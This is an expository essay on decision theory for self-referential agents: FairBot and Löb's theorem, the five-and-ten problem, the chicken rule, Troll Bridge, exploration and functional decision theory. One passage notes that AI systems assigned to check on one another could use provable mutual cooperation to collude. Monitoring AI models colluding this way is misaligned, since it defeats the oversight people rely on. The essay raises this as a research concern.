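Now suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code. The simplest way for a program to cooperate safely is to cooperate only with exact copies of itself, but then adding even a comment to one copy's code would end the cooperation. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. If its proof system is sound, FairBot never cooperates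 with an opponent that defects against it.

When FairBot plays against itself, both copies cooperate. This is surprising because each copy seems to wait for a proof about the other, which suggests that both searches will fail. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and all of them got it wrong at first. Let P be "both programs cooperate". If P is provable, each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate. The system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves P. Barasz and colleagues credit the result to an unpublished draft by Slepnev. Critch's bounded theorem extends it to programs that search only up to some limit, even if the two programs are written in different languages.

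Like A, FairBot makes its sentence true by acting on the proof, but FairBot's sentence describes what both players actually do, and no part of it is true merely because somebody didn't act. Soundness therefore guarantees that the opponent cooperates, whereas it doesn't guarantee anything about what the ten would have paid A.

The outcome still depends on which sentence a programmer tells the program to try to prove. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) also considers the reverse of FairBot, CupodBot, which defects if it can prove that its opponent defects and otherwise cooperates. When two CupodBots with a large enough search limit meet, both defect, although CupodBot sounds more generous than FairBot. A proof of mutual defection makes itself true in the same way, and as with A, the programs do not take their default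 action.

Duclaux and colleagues also solved the open problem of what happens when a FairBot meets a CupodBot with the same search limit. Each program is the other with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped. In their proof system, swapping the two throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length, so the programs must make opposite choices. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever the limit. AI systems wrote most of the formal proofs, and the proof checker Lean verified all of them.

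Cooperation between the players isn't always good for everyone else. Duclaux and colleagues are interested in AI systems whose job is to check on one another, where mutual cooperation may amount to collusion.

They also found a limit to what such programs can prove. A program can sometimes prove with little work that a search succeeds, because the result makes itself true. Proving that a search fails can take more work than the search itself. For example, suppose a program searches for a proof, of at most k characters, that it defects against itself. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. A sound system can't contain such a proof, so the search fails and the program defects. If the system could always prove within k characters that a failed search of this length had failed, it could also prove that the program defects, and the search would have succeeded.

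A proof that A returns 10 would likewise have to show that a search fails, because A takes the ten when its search finds nothing. For some pairs of programs, this leaves the outcome open. In one such pair, FairBot plays a program that cooperates with everyone except CupodBot, but only after searching for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot. To cooperate, FairBot has to prove within the same limit that this search fails. Duclaux and colleagues link the answer to an unsolved problem about how long a proof a system needs to show that it contains no short contradiction. If FairBot's proof fits within the limit, both programs cooperate, and if it doesn't, FairBot defects.

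## Agents made to keep every action open

A spurious proof about the ten depends on the agent not taking the ten. One way to block such proofs is to ensure the agent can never prove that it won't take an action. Nesov's chicken rule does this by making the agent immediately take any action it finds a proof it won't take. A sound system proves nothing false, so it can't contain such a proof, because the agent would make the conclusion false by taking the action. The rule is named after the game in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses.

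### The chicken rule on the two bills

Slepnev built the rule into a complete agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011). The agent reasons in a formal system S, such as Peano arithmetic, and can use its oracle to check whether S proves any given statement.

1. If S proves that the agent doesn't take some action, the agent takes that action.
2. Otherwise, it finds a payoff for each action such that S proves "if I take this action, I get this payoff". If there is an action with no such payoff, it gives up.
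3. It takes the action with the highest payoff it has found.

Slepnev proves that this agent gets the million in Newcomb's problem. The same proof works for the two bills:

1. S proves "if the agent takes the five, it gets $5" and "if the agent takes the ten, it gets $10". Both follow from the code of the universe alone.
2. Suppose S also proves some other payoff for the ten, say $0.
3. The payoff can't be both $10 and $0, so S proves that the agent doesn't take the ten.
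4. The chicken rule now applies. The agent takes the ten, unless S has also ruled out the five and the agent checks the five first. Either way, it takes a bill that S proved it wouldn't take.
5. S has therefore proved something false, so it isn't sound.

If S is sound, the agent finds only $5 for the five and $10 for the ten, and takes the ten. Lines 4 and 5 apply in any universe, so S never proves that this agent won't take a given action. "If the agent takes the five, it gets a million dollars" is still vacuously true, but S can't prove it from the fact that the agent leaves the five.

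Slepnev originally wrote that a second payoff would make S inconsistent, and changed this to "unsound" after a reader pointed out a gap. For the action the agent checks first, consistency is enough. If S proved that the agent doesn't take that action, S could also prove that this proof exists and therefore, by the chicken rule, that the agent does take it. For the other action, S would also have to prove that the earlier check found nothing, which a consistent S can't do.

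S can't prove its own soundness either, so it can't reproduce the whole argument. Someone who trusts S can predict that the agent will take the ten, but the agent can't. The agent's choice is fixed, but the oracle keeps that fact, in Slepnev's phrase, "just out of the formal system's reach".

### Doing without the oracle

No real program has such an oracle. If the agent searches up to a fixed limit instead, somebody has to choose the limit, and the code of the universe doesn't say how high it should be. If the agent stops at the first payoff it can prove for each action, it may stop at a spurious one. Slepnev's next model, *A model of UDT without proof limits*, has the agent set its own limit:

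1. It searches for proofs of "if I take this action, I get this payoff" until it has one for every action.
2. Let L be the length of the longest of these proofs. The agent searches all proofs of up to 10^L characters for one that shows it doesn't take some action. If it finds one, it takes that action.
3. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest payoff from step 1.

This helps in the earlier universe with the long calculation, where the honest proof about the ten takes a million characters and a spurious one would take only 50,000. The agent would find the spurious proof first, but it would then search all proofs up to at least 10^50,000 characters long. These include the honest proof and the combination of the two, which shows that the agent doesn't take the ten. The agent would then take the ten, so the system would have proved something false. A sound system therefore doesn't contain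 the short spurious proof. Nesov explained that the second step makes spurious proofs much longer than honest ones, rather than just checking that they are.

The system still proves that the agent doesn't take the five, but the proof is too long for the agent to find, as with any search with a limit.

The model fails if the honest proof is too long even for the second search. Slepnev thought it was probably possible to construct such a universe, but hadn't found one. The guarantee also depends on the details of the universe's code. A different program that always returns the same payoff as the original may require a much longer honest proof, and the argument may no longer work.

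### What the rule costs

Benson-Tilsen objects that an agent with the chicken rule seems to sabotage its self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could rewrite its code would keep the rule.

Suppose the agent has a third option, to burn both bills, and its engineers want it to know that it will never do this. If the agent's proof system is sound, it can't prove this, and if the engineers add "this agent never burns the bills" as an axiom, the agent burns them. An agent that chose the action with the highest provable payoff also reacted badly to a false axiom about itself, but in this case the axiom would have been true if the engineers hadn't added it.

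The rule is also hard to extend to probabilities. The obvious version has the agent take any action it assigns probability zero. Benson-Tilsen warns that in one framework for probabilities over logical theories, this version may only guarantee each action an infinitesimal probability, which is greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number.

One critic argued that the rule checks for the wrong kind of proof. Imagine an agent that always pictures a bill's number just before taking that bill, and never at any other time. Its brain scans show that it is about to picture a five. If it took the ten, it would have pictured a ten. Supposing that it takes the ten therefore contradicts the scans, and any payoff follows from a contradiction. The critic thought the rule would never apply, because the scans are evidence about the picture rather than the choice. A reliable predictor could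 replace the mental picture.

A reader replied that there are two possible worlds, one where the agent imagines taking the five and does, and another where it imagines taking the ten and does. The critic answered that the problem concerns an agent that takes the five but imagines taking the ten. The reader still thought it looked like a mental quirk, not a fundamental problem.

The example doesn't defeat Slepnev's agent with the oracle. If S proves that the agent won't picture a ten and that it can't take the ten without picturing one, S also proves that it doesn't take the ten. The oracle reports this, and the agent takes the ten. So a sound S can't prove both premises. The objection still works against an agent that searches less thoroughly for proofs about its choice than for proofs about payoffs. The critic also complained that the rule forbids one contradiction without explaining how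 to work out what would happen if the agent chose differently, and that complaint is harder to answer.

### Troll Bridge

The Troll Bridge problem shows how this gap can mislead an agent. Demski has written about the problem and credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. The agent can cross a bridge, which is worth 10 if it crosses safely, or wade through a stream, which is worth 0. If the agent crosses for a dumb reason, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. In the first version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and the agent's proof system is inconsistent.

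The agent tries the payoffs from highest to lowest and takes the first action it can prove has the payoff it is trying. This order serves the same purpose as the chicken rule. The agent can easily prove that wading is worth 0, so it crosses if it can prove that crossing is worth 10, and otherwise wades.

Let D be the sentence "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10".

1. Suppose D is provable and the agent crosses.
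2. The agent crosses only if it has proved that crossing is worth 10. Combined with D, this proves that it doesn't cross.
3. The system can also check the proof that made the agent cross, so it proves that the agent does cross.
4. The system has proved a contradiction, so the troll blows up the bridge and the payoff is −10.
5. So if D is provable, D is true. The system can follow this reasoning itself, so by Löb's theorem it proves D.

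The agent concludes that the bridge would blow up, and wades. Wading is reasonable for an agent that acts only on proof, because it can't prove its own consistency and so can't prove that the bridge is safe. But the agent shouldn't be certain that the bridge would blow up. It reasons as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

The chicken rule works as intended here. The system never proves that the agent won't cross, and it proves only one payoff for each action, but the payoff for crossing is still wrong. The example seems to have first appeared, without the troll, in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, which calls the reasoning "causally backwards". The proof search causes the agent to cross, but the argument starts from the crossing and works back to what the search must have found.

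An agent that weighs risks should do better. Suppose it assigns probability one to everything it can prove and zero to everything it can disprove, and chooses the action with the higher expected payoff, wading if the two are equal. It also takes any action to which it assigns probability zero, and the troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because it assigned crossing probability zero. If the agent thought there was a 1 per cent chance of an explosion, crossing would be worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10, or 9.8, so it should cross.

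The agent wades anyway. Suppose it can prove that crossing leads to −10. It then values crossing at −10 and wading at 0, so it would cross only because of the rule about probability zero, and the troll would blow up the bridge. So if the agent can prove that crossing leads to −10, then crossing does lead to −10, and by Löb's theorem the agent can prove it. The agent would still wade if the explosion took away only a millionth of a point, because it is certain that crossing would cause the explosion.

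One commenter pointed out that the proof depends on what the agent does by default. Demski replied that if the agent crosses when the expected payoffs are equal, the troll can adapt and blow up the bridge in that case too. Another commenter doubted that Löb's theorem applies to an agent that can find only finitely many proofs. Demski holds that it is enough for the agent to accept the proofs it finds and eventually find this one, though he gives the detailed argument only for an ideal reasoner.

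Others thought the agent's reasoning might be sane. If it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is safe. That would also prove its own system consistent, which only an inconsistent system can do. Demski agreed that this reasoning isn't obviously wrong for an agent that acts only on proof, but he compared the agent that weighs risks to a chess player who can sacrifice a queen and force checkmate in four moves. The player reasons that only bad players put their queen in danger, that a bad player would bungle the rest, and that the sacrifice would therefore fail. It is reasonable to be suspicious of queen sacrifices in general, but the player should work out whether this one is good before counting it as evidence of incompetence.

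Another commenter observed that someone who sees the agent step onto the bridge should expect an explosion, because the agent's code shows that it would cross only if something had gone wrong. But the agent itself needs to know only what crossing would cause, not what crossing would reveal about the agent.

### Taking the second-best bill

In a version of the problem with two bills, taking the five pays $5. Taking the ten pays $10, unless Peano arithmetic proves that the agent doesn't take it, in which case it pays nothing. A program that simply takes the ten gets $10, because Peano arithmetic can't prove the false statement that it doesn't. But an agent that reasons in Peano arithmetic and tries the payoffs from highest to lowest takes the five, and so gets $5 less. This kind of agent is called a modal agent because researchers study it with a modal logic that has a symbol for "it is provable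 that".

Let Z be "if the agent takes the ten, it gets nothing".

1. Suppose Z is provable and the agent takes the ten.
2. The agent can prove that the five pays $5, so it would take the ten only if it had proved that the ten pays $10 or $5.
3. Combined with Z, this proves that the agent doesn't take the ten.
4. The ten pays nothing if there is such a proof, so Z is true.
5. So if Z is provable, it is true, and by Löb's theorem it is provable.

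To value the ten, the agent considers every situation that fits its axioms and in which it takes the ten. All of these situations contain an apparent proof that it doesn't take the ten, because it takes the ten only when such a proof sets off the equivalent of the chicken rule. They fit the axioms because Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. The ten pays nothing in these situations, so the agent rejects it and takes the five.

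The agent's failure here counts against it because it could have taken the ten and got $10. It would be unfair to expect an agent to do well in a universe built to punish it whatever it does and reward any agent that acts differently, since no other action would have helped it there. The agent also gets no warning that anything is wrong, because it has exactly one proven payoff for each bill. In some universes it can't prove any payoff, so it can at least detect that it is guessing.

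### Exploration

Agents that learn from experience can also hold false beliefs about actions they never take. Garrabrant describes this in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. It works like a market in which traders bet on the statements, the prices serve as probabilities, and traders who bet badly lose money.

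Suppose one very rich trader keeps betting that the agent will get nothing if it takes the ten. The agent relies on the market's prices, so it takes the five. The bet applied only if the agent took the ten, so the market cancels it and returns the stake. The trader can do this every day without losing money, and the agent never finds out what the ten pays.

Exploration solves this by making the agent act at random now and then. Suppose it picks a bill at random on two days out of a hundred. Over 10,000 days it takes the ten at random about 100 times and gets $10 each time, so the trader loses those bets and the agent learns to prefer the ten. From then on it takes the five on about one day in a hundred and averages $9.95 a day.

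One reader asked whether the market could assign every action a minimum probability instead of having the agent sometimes act at random. The reply was that a minimum probability isn't enough, because the trader loses money only if the agent sometimes actually takes the ten.

Exploring the five costs this agent about five cents a day, but some actions are disastrous. Garrabrant points out that an agent making many decisions would eventually take a disastrous one at random.

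The agent must also be unable to predict when it will explore. If it explores every hundredth day and knows this, the trader can bet only on what the ten pays on the other ninety-nine days. The agent never takes the ten on those days, so the market cancels every bet. The agent may learn that the ten pays $10 on exploration days and still believe that it pays nothing on the rest.

### A random act and a policy

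An action may have different results when an agent takes it at random than when the agent takes it as a policy. Suppose the owner of a warehouse wants to know whether the night guard is worth the wages. On one random night in a hundred, the owner secretly sends the guard home. After ten years there have been about 36 such nights and no break-ins, so the owner dismisses the guard. Burglars soon notice, and the warehouse is no longer safe. The experiment showed only that nothing happens when the guard is away and burglars expect a guard to be there, not what happens once they expect an empty building.

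Garrabrant gives a version of the five-and-ten problem with the same structure. The agent gets a reward for taking the ten, but a much larger one for being predicted to take the five. The predictor knows exactly what the agent knows, so it can't tell when the agent will explore. For example, suppose the agent keeps the bill it takes and also receives $100 times the probability the predictor assigns to the agent taking the five. If the agent explores on two days in a hundred, that probability is 0.99 when it usually takes the five and 0.01 when it usually takes the ten.

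| What the agent usually takes | Total on a day it takes the five | Total on a day it takes the ten | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five | $104 | $109 | $104.05 |
| The ten | $6 | $11 | $10.95 |

If the agent starts by usually taking the five, it earns $5 more when it occasionally takes the ten at random, so it switches to the ten. The predictor learns of the change, and the bonus drops from $99 to $1. When the agent now takes the five at random, it earns $5 less than with the ten, so it has no reason to switch back. It has correctly learned that the ten is worth $5 more on any given day, but it earns about $93 a day less than when it usually took the five.

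A causal decision theorist would defend taking the ten each day, as in Newcomb's problem. But this agent is supposed to be an evidential reasoner, so it should take into account that a habit of taking the five goes with a large bonus. Exploration hides this connection from the agent, because the bonus is the same whichever bill it takes at random.

Something similar happens in the prisoner's dilemma when the agent plays an opponent of similar ability that tries to imitate it. The payoffs are the same as in Critch's version. While both players usually cooperate, the agent earns 3 when it defects at random, because the opponent can't foresee it. The agent learns to defect, the opponent learns to expect this and defects too, and both end up with 1 instead of 2.

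If the predictor could foresee exploration, the agent would learn to take the five, because taking the five at random would earn $105 and taking the ten at random only $10. But the agent can learn about the ten only if it can't predict the random bits that drive its exploration, and a predictor that knows no more than the agent can't predict them either.

Garrabrant's second obstacle remains even with a much more powerful predictor. Suppose the agent sees the result of a coin toss and the predictor doesn't. On heads, the agent receives $100 if the predictor foresees that it would have taken the five on tails. Either way, the agent keeps the bill it takes. Always taking the ten earns $10. Taking the ten on heads and the five on tails earns $110 or $5, for an average of $57.50.

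The agent learns to take the ten whether the coin lands heads or tails. On tails there is no bonus, so the ten is better. On heads the bonus depends on what the agent would have done on tails, and it can't change that by choosing a different bill now. Before the toss, it would want to commit to taking the five on tails, so it would prefer to replace its decision theory. Garrabrant compares this to keeping a secret, since someone with nothing to hide may still refuse to answer questions so that refusing reveals nothing when they do have something to hide. An agent with ordinary probabilities could use its beliefs from before the toss to choose its whole policy. Garrabrant knew of no way to do this with a logical inductor, which has no comparable earlier beliefs to return to.

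### The failure that the repairs share

Demski points out that the chicken rule turns into exploration in a few small steps. Under the original rule, an agent takes an action if it proves that it won't. The rule can be changed so that the agent takes an action if it assigns that action probability zero, then if it assigns a probability below some small threshold, and finally at random with a small probability. In each version, the agent sometimes takes an action for a reason other than its expected payoff.

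This error causes the failures in Troll Bridge, in the version where the modal agent takes the five, and in Garrabrant's version with the predictor. The agent judges an action by cases in which the repair made it take that action, and assumes that the same result would follow if it chose the action on its merits. The agent that took the ten only when a cosmic ray had damaged it made the same mistake. These unusual cases make a good action look bad in Troll Bridge and make the ten look like the better policy in the version with the predictor.

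In a version of Troll Bridge for agents that explore, the troll also blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses at random. According to Demski, a logical inductor might cross safely for a long time, then find the proof that crossing is disastrous and stop. A simpler learner that doesn't reason about proofs might never learn to cross, because the bridge blows up on every random attempt. But if it starts out confident enough that crossing is good, it can keep crossing on purpose and getting 10.

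Each repair also has its own problem. Exploration sometimes makes an agent take a disastrous action. The chicken rule never forces an action if the agent's system is sound. The agent with the hidden coin toss has correctly learned what each bill pays after heads and after tails, but it chooses only after seeing the coin.

Demski doesn't think Troll Bridge is a good enough reason to abandon the chicken rule. Without the rule, agents would again be open to spurious proofs, which he considers much more common than problems like Troll Bridge.

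## Agents that set the choice by hand

The chicken rule and exploration both change what the agent does. An agent can instead change only how it imagines taking a bill, by applying Pearl's intervention to its own choice. To value the five, it ignores everything that might lead it to take the five, sets its action to "five" by hand, and works out what it would be paid.

### Intervention on the two bills

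The simplest diagram has three nodes in a row:

what the agent knows → its action → its money

The agent knows what each bill is worth. The equation for the action picks the bill that is worth more according to that knowledge, and the equation for the money gives $5 for the five and $10 for the ten. If nobody interferes, the result is "ten" and $10. The agent compares the bills like this:

1. It makes a copy of the model and deletes the equation for the action.
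2. It sets the action to "five" and recomputes the money, which comes to $5.
3. It makes a fresh copy, deletes the same equation and sets the action to "ten". The money comes to $10.
4. It takes the ten.

Nesov's version of the problem needs the premise that the agent takes whichever bill is worth more. In the model, that premise is the equation for the action. Once the agent deletes that equation, "I take the five" implies nothing about what the five is worth. The agent can still believe it is a money-optimizer, as long as it doesn't use that belief to work out how much it would get by taking the five.

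The heavy ghost argument doesn't work here either. It requires the agent to suppose that it takes the five while knowing that it doesn't, but once the equation is deleted, the model no longer implies that it doesn't. Each copy of the model is consistent. The agent can even be certain that it will take the ten and still evaluate taking the five, because intervention never divides by the probability of the act.

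Intervention also deals with the cosmic rays that misled the updating agent. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) describes an agent who chooses between $1 and $100. Very rarely, a ray makes her do the opposite of what she otherwise would, and she then has to pay $1,000 for a medical check-up. If she otherwise always takes the $1, updating makes the $100 look worth −$900. If she intervenes instead, she treats the chance of a ray as equally tiny for either bill, so she takes the $100. If someone had warned her that she takes the $100 only when a ray has hit her, the warning would be false.

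### Altered copies of the agent

A program that has only its own code and the code of its universe has no diagram to cut. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* suggests it could consider altered copies of itself. The agent numbers its decisions. At decision 7, for example, it imagines one copy of itself for each action. Each copy behaves as the agent would, except that at decision 7 it takes its assigned action without deliberating. If the agent can prove that one of the copies does best, it takes that copy's action.

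Another proposal makes the same change to Demski and Garrabrant's programs A and U. The original U calls A and pays according to what A returns. The new U does this for any agent it is given as input. A now looks for proofs about what U pays to a copy of A altered to return 10, rather than proofs about what happens "if A returns 10".

This blocks the spurious proof. The troublesome sentence is now "U pays 5 to the copy that returns 5, and 0 to the copy that returns 10". In the original version, if A found a proof of the sentence and took the five, the claim about the ten would be vacuously true. Now it would still be false, because the altered copy returns 10 whatever A does, and U pays it 10. A sound system can't prove a false sentence, so Löb's theorem can't be used to derive this one. The order in which A tries proofs also no longer matters, since it can prove only the correct payoffs.

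The proposal works because U takes the agent as an input. A commenter on *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* thought that this kind of solution brings back a Cartesian barrier, a clean separation between the process that decides and everything else. Another asked how an agent that can't be cleanly separated from its surroundings would work out the payoff of a different agent in its position. The five-and-ten problem arises only for agents that can't be separated in this way.

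The three-node diagram has the same weakness, because someone has to decide what counts as the action. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein point out that an accurate enough model of the world would contain transistors or neurons, with no single node for the agent's action. One can often draw a boundary around the part of the model that represents the action, but this gets difficult if, for example, the agent runs on several machines at once.

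### Two identical programs

One reader replied that the second proposal was basically causal decision theory, and so might fail on problems that other approaches were designed to solve. In those problems, some other part of the world computes the same choice as the agent.

Suppose two identical programs play a prisoner's dilemma in separate rooms. Each knows that the other is identical, and each cares only about its own payoff, which is the same as in Critch's version:

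| | The other program cooperates | The other program defects |
|---|---|---|
| This program cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| This program defects | 3 | 1 |

Each program considers altered copies of itself but leaves the program in the other room unaltered. Let p be the probability that the other program cooperates. Cooperating is worth 2p, and defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 2p + 1. Defecting is better by 1 whatever p is, so both programs defect and each get 1.

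If both programs had cooperated, each would have received 2. Their calculations included payoffs of 3 and 0, but neither program could receive those because identical programs with identical inputs make the same choice.

The proposal's author later described a related failure, in which the agent faces an opponent that can read its code and cooperates only with programs whose cooperation depends on the opponent's own. The opponent defects against a copy of the agent altered to cooperate, because that copy would cooperate whatever the opponent did. The opponent also defects against a copy altered to defect. The agent therefore finds that it would get 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, and it defects. The author accepted this failure because the aim had been to find a formalism that could handle even very simple choices, such as the five-and-ten problem.

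Soares and Fallenstein think the identical programs make a mistake by defecting, but acknowledge that many decision theorists consider it rational to defect against a perfect copy of oneself. Schwarz agrees with those theorists in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He accepts that players who cooperate do better, but he would achieve cooperation by changing what the players want. If each program cared about the other's payoff as much as its own, it would add the two together. The total is 4 if both cooperate, 3 if one does and 2 if neither does. Cooperating would raise the total by 1 whatever the other program did, so a causal reasoner would cooperate.

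This is a sensible way to build cooperative programs, but it doesn't settle what a selfish program should do. Defecting against a copy has serious defenders, so the example counts less against intervening on the act than the five-and-ten problem counts against acting on spurious proofs.

### Setting the output of the algorithm

In timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky proposed intervening in a different place. The diagram has a node for the abstract computation that the agent carries out, with an arrow to every physical process that carries out the same computation. For the identical programs, a single node leads to both actions. The agent cooperates because it gets 2 if it sets that node to "cooperate", which makes both programs cooperate, and only 1 if it sets the node to "defect", which makes both defect.

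Functional decision theory develops this idea. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and its copy to two calculators that both work out 6288 + 1048. If one shows 7336, you can be fairly sure that the other will too, even if they are on opposite sides of the universe and have no history in common. But if both happen to be pink, that is a coincidence, and had you bought a green one instead, the other would still be pink. When a functional agent imagines making a different choice, it keeps links like the one between the answers and ignores coincidences like the shared colour.

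This is why a timeless agent doesn't behave like an evidential agent. Yudkowsky gives the example of a gene that makes people likely both to chew gum and to die of throat abscesses. Gum protects against the abscesses, lowering the death rate from 99 to 89 per cent among people with the gene and from 11 to 8 per cent among people without it. But most gum-chewers have the gene, so choosing to chew is evidence of having it, and an evidential agent may refuse the gum. A timeless agent chews it, because the gene doesn't compute the agent's decision. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has in effect computed the agent's decision in advance, so a timeless agent takes only box B.

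The other player doesn't have to be an exact copy. Soares and Fallenstein consider an opponent that does the same as the agent 80 per cent of the time and the opposite otherwise. Let V be the agent's payoff, and write do(...) for an intervention:

| Theory | What the agent maximises | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | Expected V, given action = a | 1.6 | 1.4 |
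| Causal | Expected V, given do(action = a) | 2p | 2p + 1 |
| Functional | Expected V, given do(output of its algorithm = a) | 1.6 | 1.4 |

The value of cooperating is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6, and the value of defecting is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. If the opponent matched the agent less than 75 per cent of the time, a functional agent would defect.

Setting the output also has consequences that many people find hard to accept. Suppose both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent, and the predictor puts $1 million in box B only if it foresees that you would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. Under functional decision theory, you should leave the $1,000 even when you can see the million, because you can expect about $990,000 if your algorithm leaves it and about $11,000 if your algorithm takes it. Schwarz calls recommendations like this insane, since you can see the million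 and would be $1,000 richer if you took both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people who reason like that almost always find box B empty.

### Supposing that a program returns what it doesn't

With only two bills on the table, functional decision theory gives the right answer. In its calculation, the agent sets its output to "five" and gets $5, then sets it to "ten" and gets $10. But to evaluate "five", it must imagine that its own program returns "five" when it in fact returns "ten". This is a counterpossible, which again raises the danger of explosion. An agent that considers altered copies avoids this counterpossible because it imagines a different program, which could exist.

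Yudkowsky and Soares would like an operation that makes a mathematical sentence true and adjusts every other probability to fit. For example, it could calculate how likely the Riemann hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture were false. They don't know how to define such an operation, so they assume that someone gives the agent a graph of what depends on what in logic, as Pearl's method needs a causal graph. They don't know how to build this graph either.

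They call the difficulty technical rather than philosophical, because mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false. This is only partly reassuring, because mathematicians don't yet know whether the conjecture is true, while the agent in the five-and-ten problem may already have proved which bill it takes. Soares and Fallenstein give a better example, the claim that the cryptography protecting the internet would fail if every problem whose solutions are easy to check were also easy to solve. That claim would still seem right even after someone had proved that some of these problems are hard to solve.

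Soares and Fallenstein describe two attempts to make this kind of reasoning precise. One uses a graph with a node for each algorithm, as in the case of the identical programs. The agent sets its own node to each action in turn, carries the change through the graph and picks the action with the best result. To build the graph, however, the agent has to recognise its own algorithm in the physical world, even if the other player runs it in another programming language or has deliberately obscured it. It is also unclear how a change to one algorithm should affect others. An opponent that copies the agent 80 per cent of the time obviously has to change too, but it is much less clear what should happen to an opponent that has only a rough model of the agent, or to an algorithm that tends to agree with the agent's without ever referring to it.

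The other attempt searches for proofs instead of using a graph, trying the possible payoffs from best to worst as the modal agent did. The agent doesn't need to find itself in the world, because the proofs cover the effects of its choice wherever they occur. With the identical programs, it finds no proof of a payoff of 3, then proves that cooperating gives a payoff of 2, and cooperates.

This method can give the wrong answer when it assesses another program. Suppose a program can take the ten, take the five or leave both bills, and its code makes it always leave both. To find which action would have been best, the method starts with a payoff of $10 and happens to check the five first. The program provably never takes the five, so "if it takes the five, it gets $10" is vacuously provable, and the method names the five as the best action. The same error can occur whenever a program provably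 avoids some action.

The method is safe when an agent applies it to its own choice because, as Benson-Tilsen showed, trying the highest payoff first works like the chicken rule. But it needs a halting oracle, and it gives no guidance when there are no suitable proofs, which may happen if chance affects the payoff. Soares and Fallenstein are also troubled by its failure with other programs, which suggests that a provable "if" may not be what a chooser needs. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), they ask which laws of logic a program would break by returning something other than what it returns, and how this would affect other programs. They leave open whether the question makes sense.

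### The length of a proof as a guide

Spurious proofs are sometimes much longer than other proofs, so perhaps an agent could use length to tell them apart. Garrabrant's informal conjecture is roughly that if "A implies B" has a short proof, and "A implies not-B" has only much longer proofs or none, then B would happen if A were true.

*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a case that has the same structure as Troll Bridge and can be stated with the two bills. Suppose the agent gets $5 for taking the five, and for taking the ten it gets $10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and nothing if it isn't. The agent takes the ten if Peano arithmetic proves "if the agent takes the ten, it gets $10", and otherwise takes the five.

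As at the bridge, the agent takes the ten only if its search succeeds, and a successful search would mean that arithmetic was inconsistent. Peano arithmetic therefore proves "if the agent takes the ten, it gets nothing". It doesn't prove the opposite, because it can't prove its own consistency, and if it were inconsistent, the agent would take the ten and get nothing. According to the conjecture, then, if the agent took the ten, it would get nothing and arithmetic would be inconsistent, whereas intuitively it would get $10 and arithmetic would be consistent.

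The problem remains if the agent searches only for proofs up to a certain length. The misleading proof that taking the ten would get it nothing stays short, because its length grows roughly with the number of digits in the limit. Any proof that taking the ten would get it $10 has to be longer than the limit, since otherwise the agent would find it and take the ten.

The misleading proof works back from the agent's action to the search that produced it. In a causal diagram, the agent would cut the link between the two before supposing that it takes a particular action. Nobody has an equally good way to cut that link in a proof, where any true statement about the agent's code can serve as a premise.

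### What philosophers make of impossible suppositions

Philosophers have long disagreed about counterpossibles, which are conditionals whose "if" clause is impossible. Kocurek surveys the dispute in *Counterpossibles*. On the standard account, "if A were true, B would be true" means that B holds in all the closest possible worlds where A holds. A possible world is a complete way things could have been. If A is impossible, there are no such worlds, so the sentence is vacuously true. David Lewis accepted this with a shrug: "If that were so, anything you like would be true!" On this view, if a program that returns "ten" had returned "five", it would have received a million dollars and it would also have received nothing.

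In *Counterpossibles*, Williamson defends the standard account and argues that some of these sentences look false because we rely on a fallible rule of thumb. When two outcomes are incompatible, we assume they can't both follow from the same supposition. It seems obvious that the program would have received five dollars, so we conclude that it wouldn't have received a million. According to Williamson, the rule is reliable for possible suppositions but not for impossible ones.

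Another paper, *Williamson on counterpossibles*, discusses one of his examples. Someone answers "11" when asked for the sum of 5 and 7, but thinks he answered "13". It seems true that if 5 + 7 were 13, he would have got the sum wrong, and false that he would have got it right. Williamson thinks examples like this fail when we think them through. If 5 + 7 were 13, then since it is also 12, 12 would equal 13. It follows that 0 would equal 1, so someone with no right answers would also have one. This is much like the derivation of $1,000 from "5 = 10", which relevance logic couldn't stop.

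If Williamson is right, a functional agent can't choose by asking which counterfactuals are true, since they all are. It might still use the rule of thumb. An agent that accepted "if I returned five, I would get five dollars" and therefore rejected every other payoff for returning five would take the ten. But the rule doesn't determine which payoff the agent accepts first.

Other philosophers, including Daniel Nolan, hold that some counterpossibles are false. *Williamson on Counterpossibles* (Berto, French and colleagues, 2017) defends this as the common-sense view. Its supporters usually keep the standard account but add impossible worlds, in which some impossible things are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* describes reasoning with counterpossibles as a common argument for accepting such worlds. In some of these worlds the program returns "five" and gets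 $5, and in others it gets a million. The million-dollar sentence is false if the five-dollar worlds are closer to the actual one.

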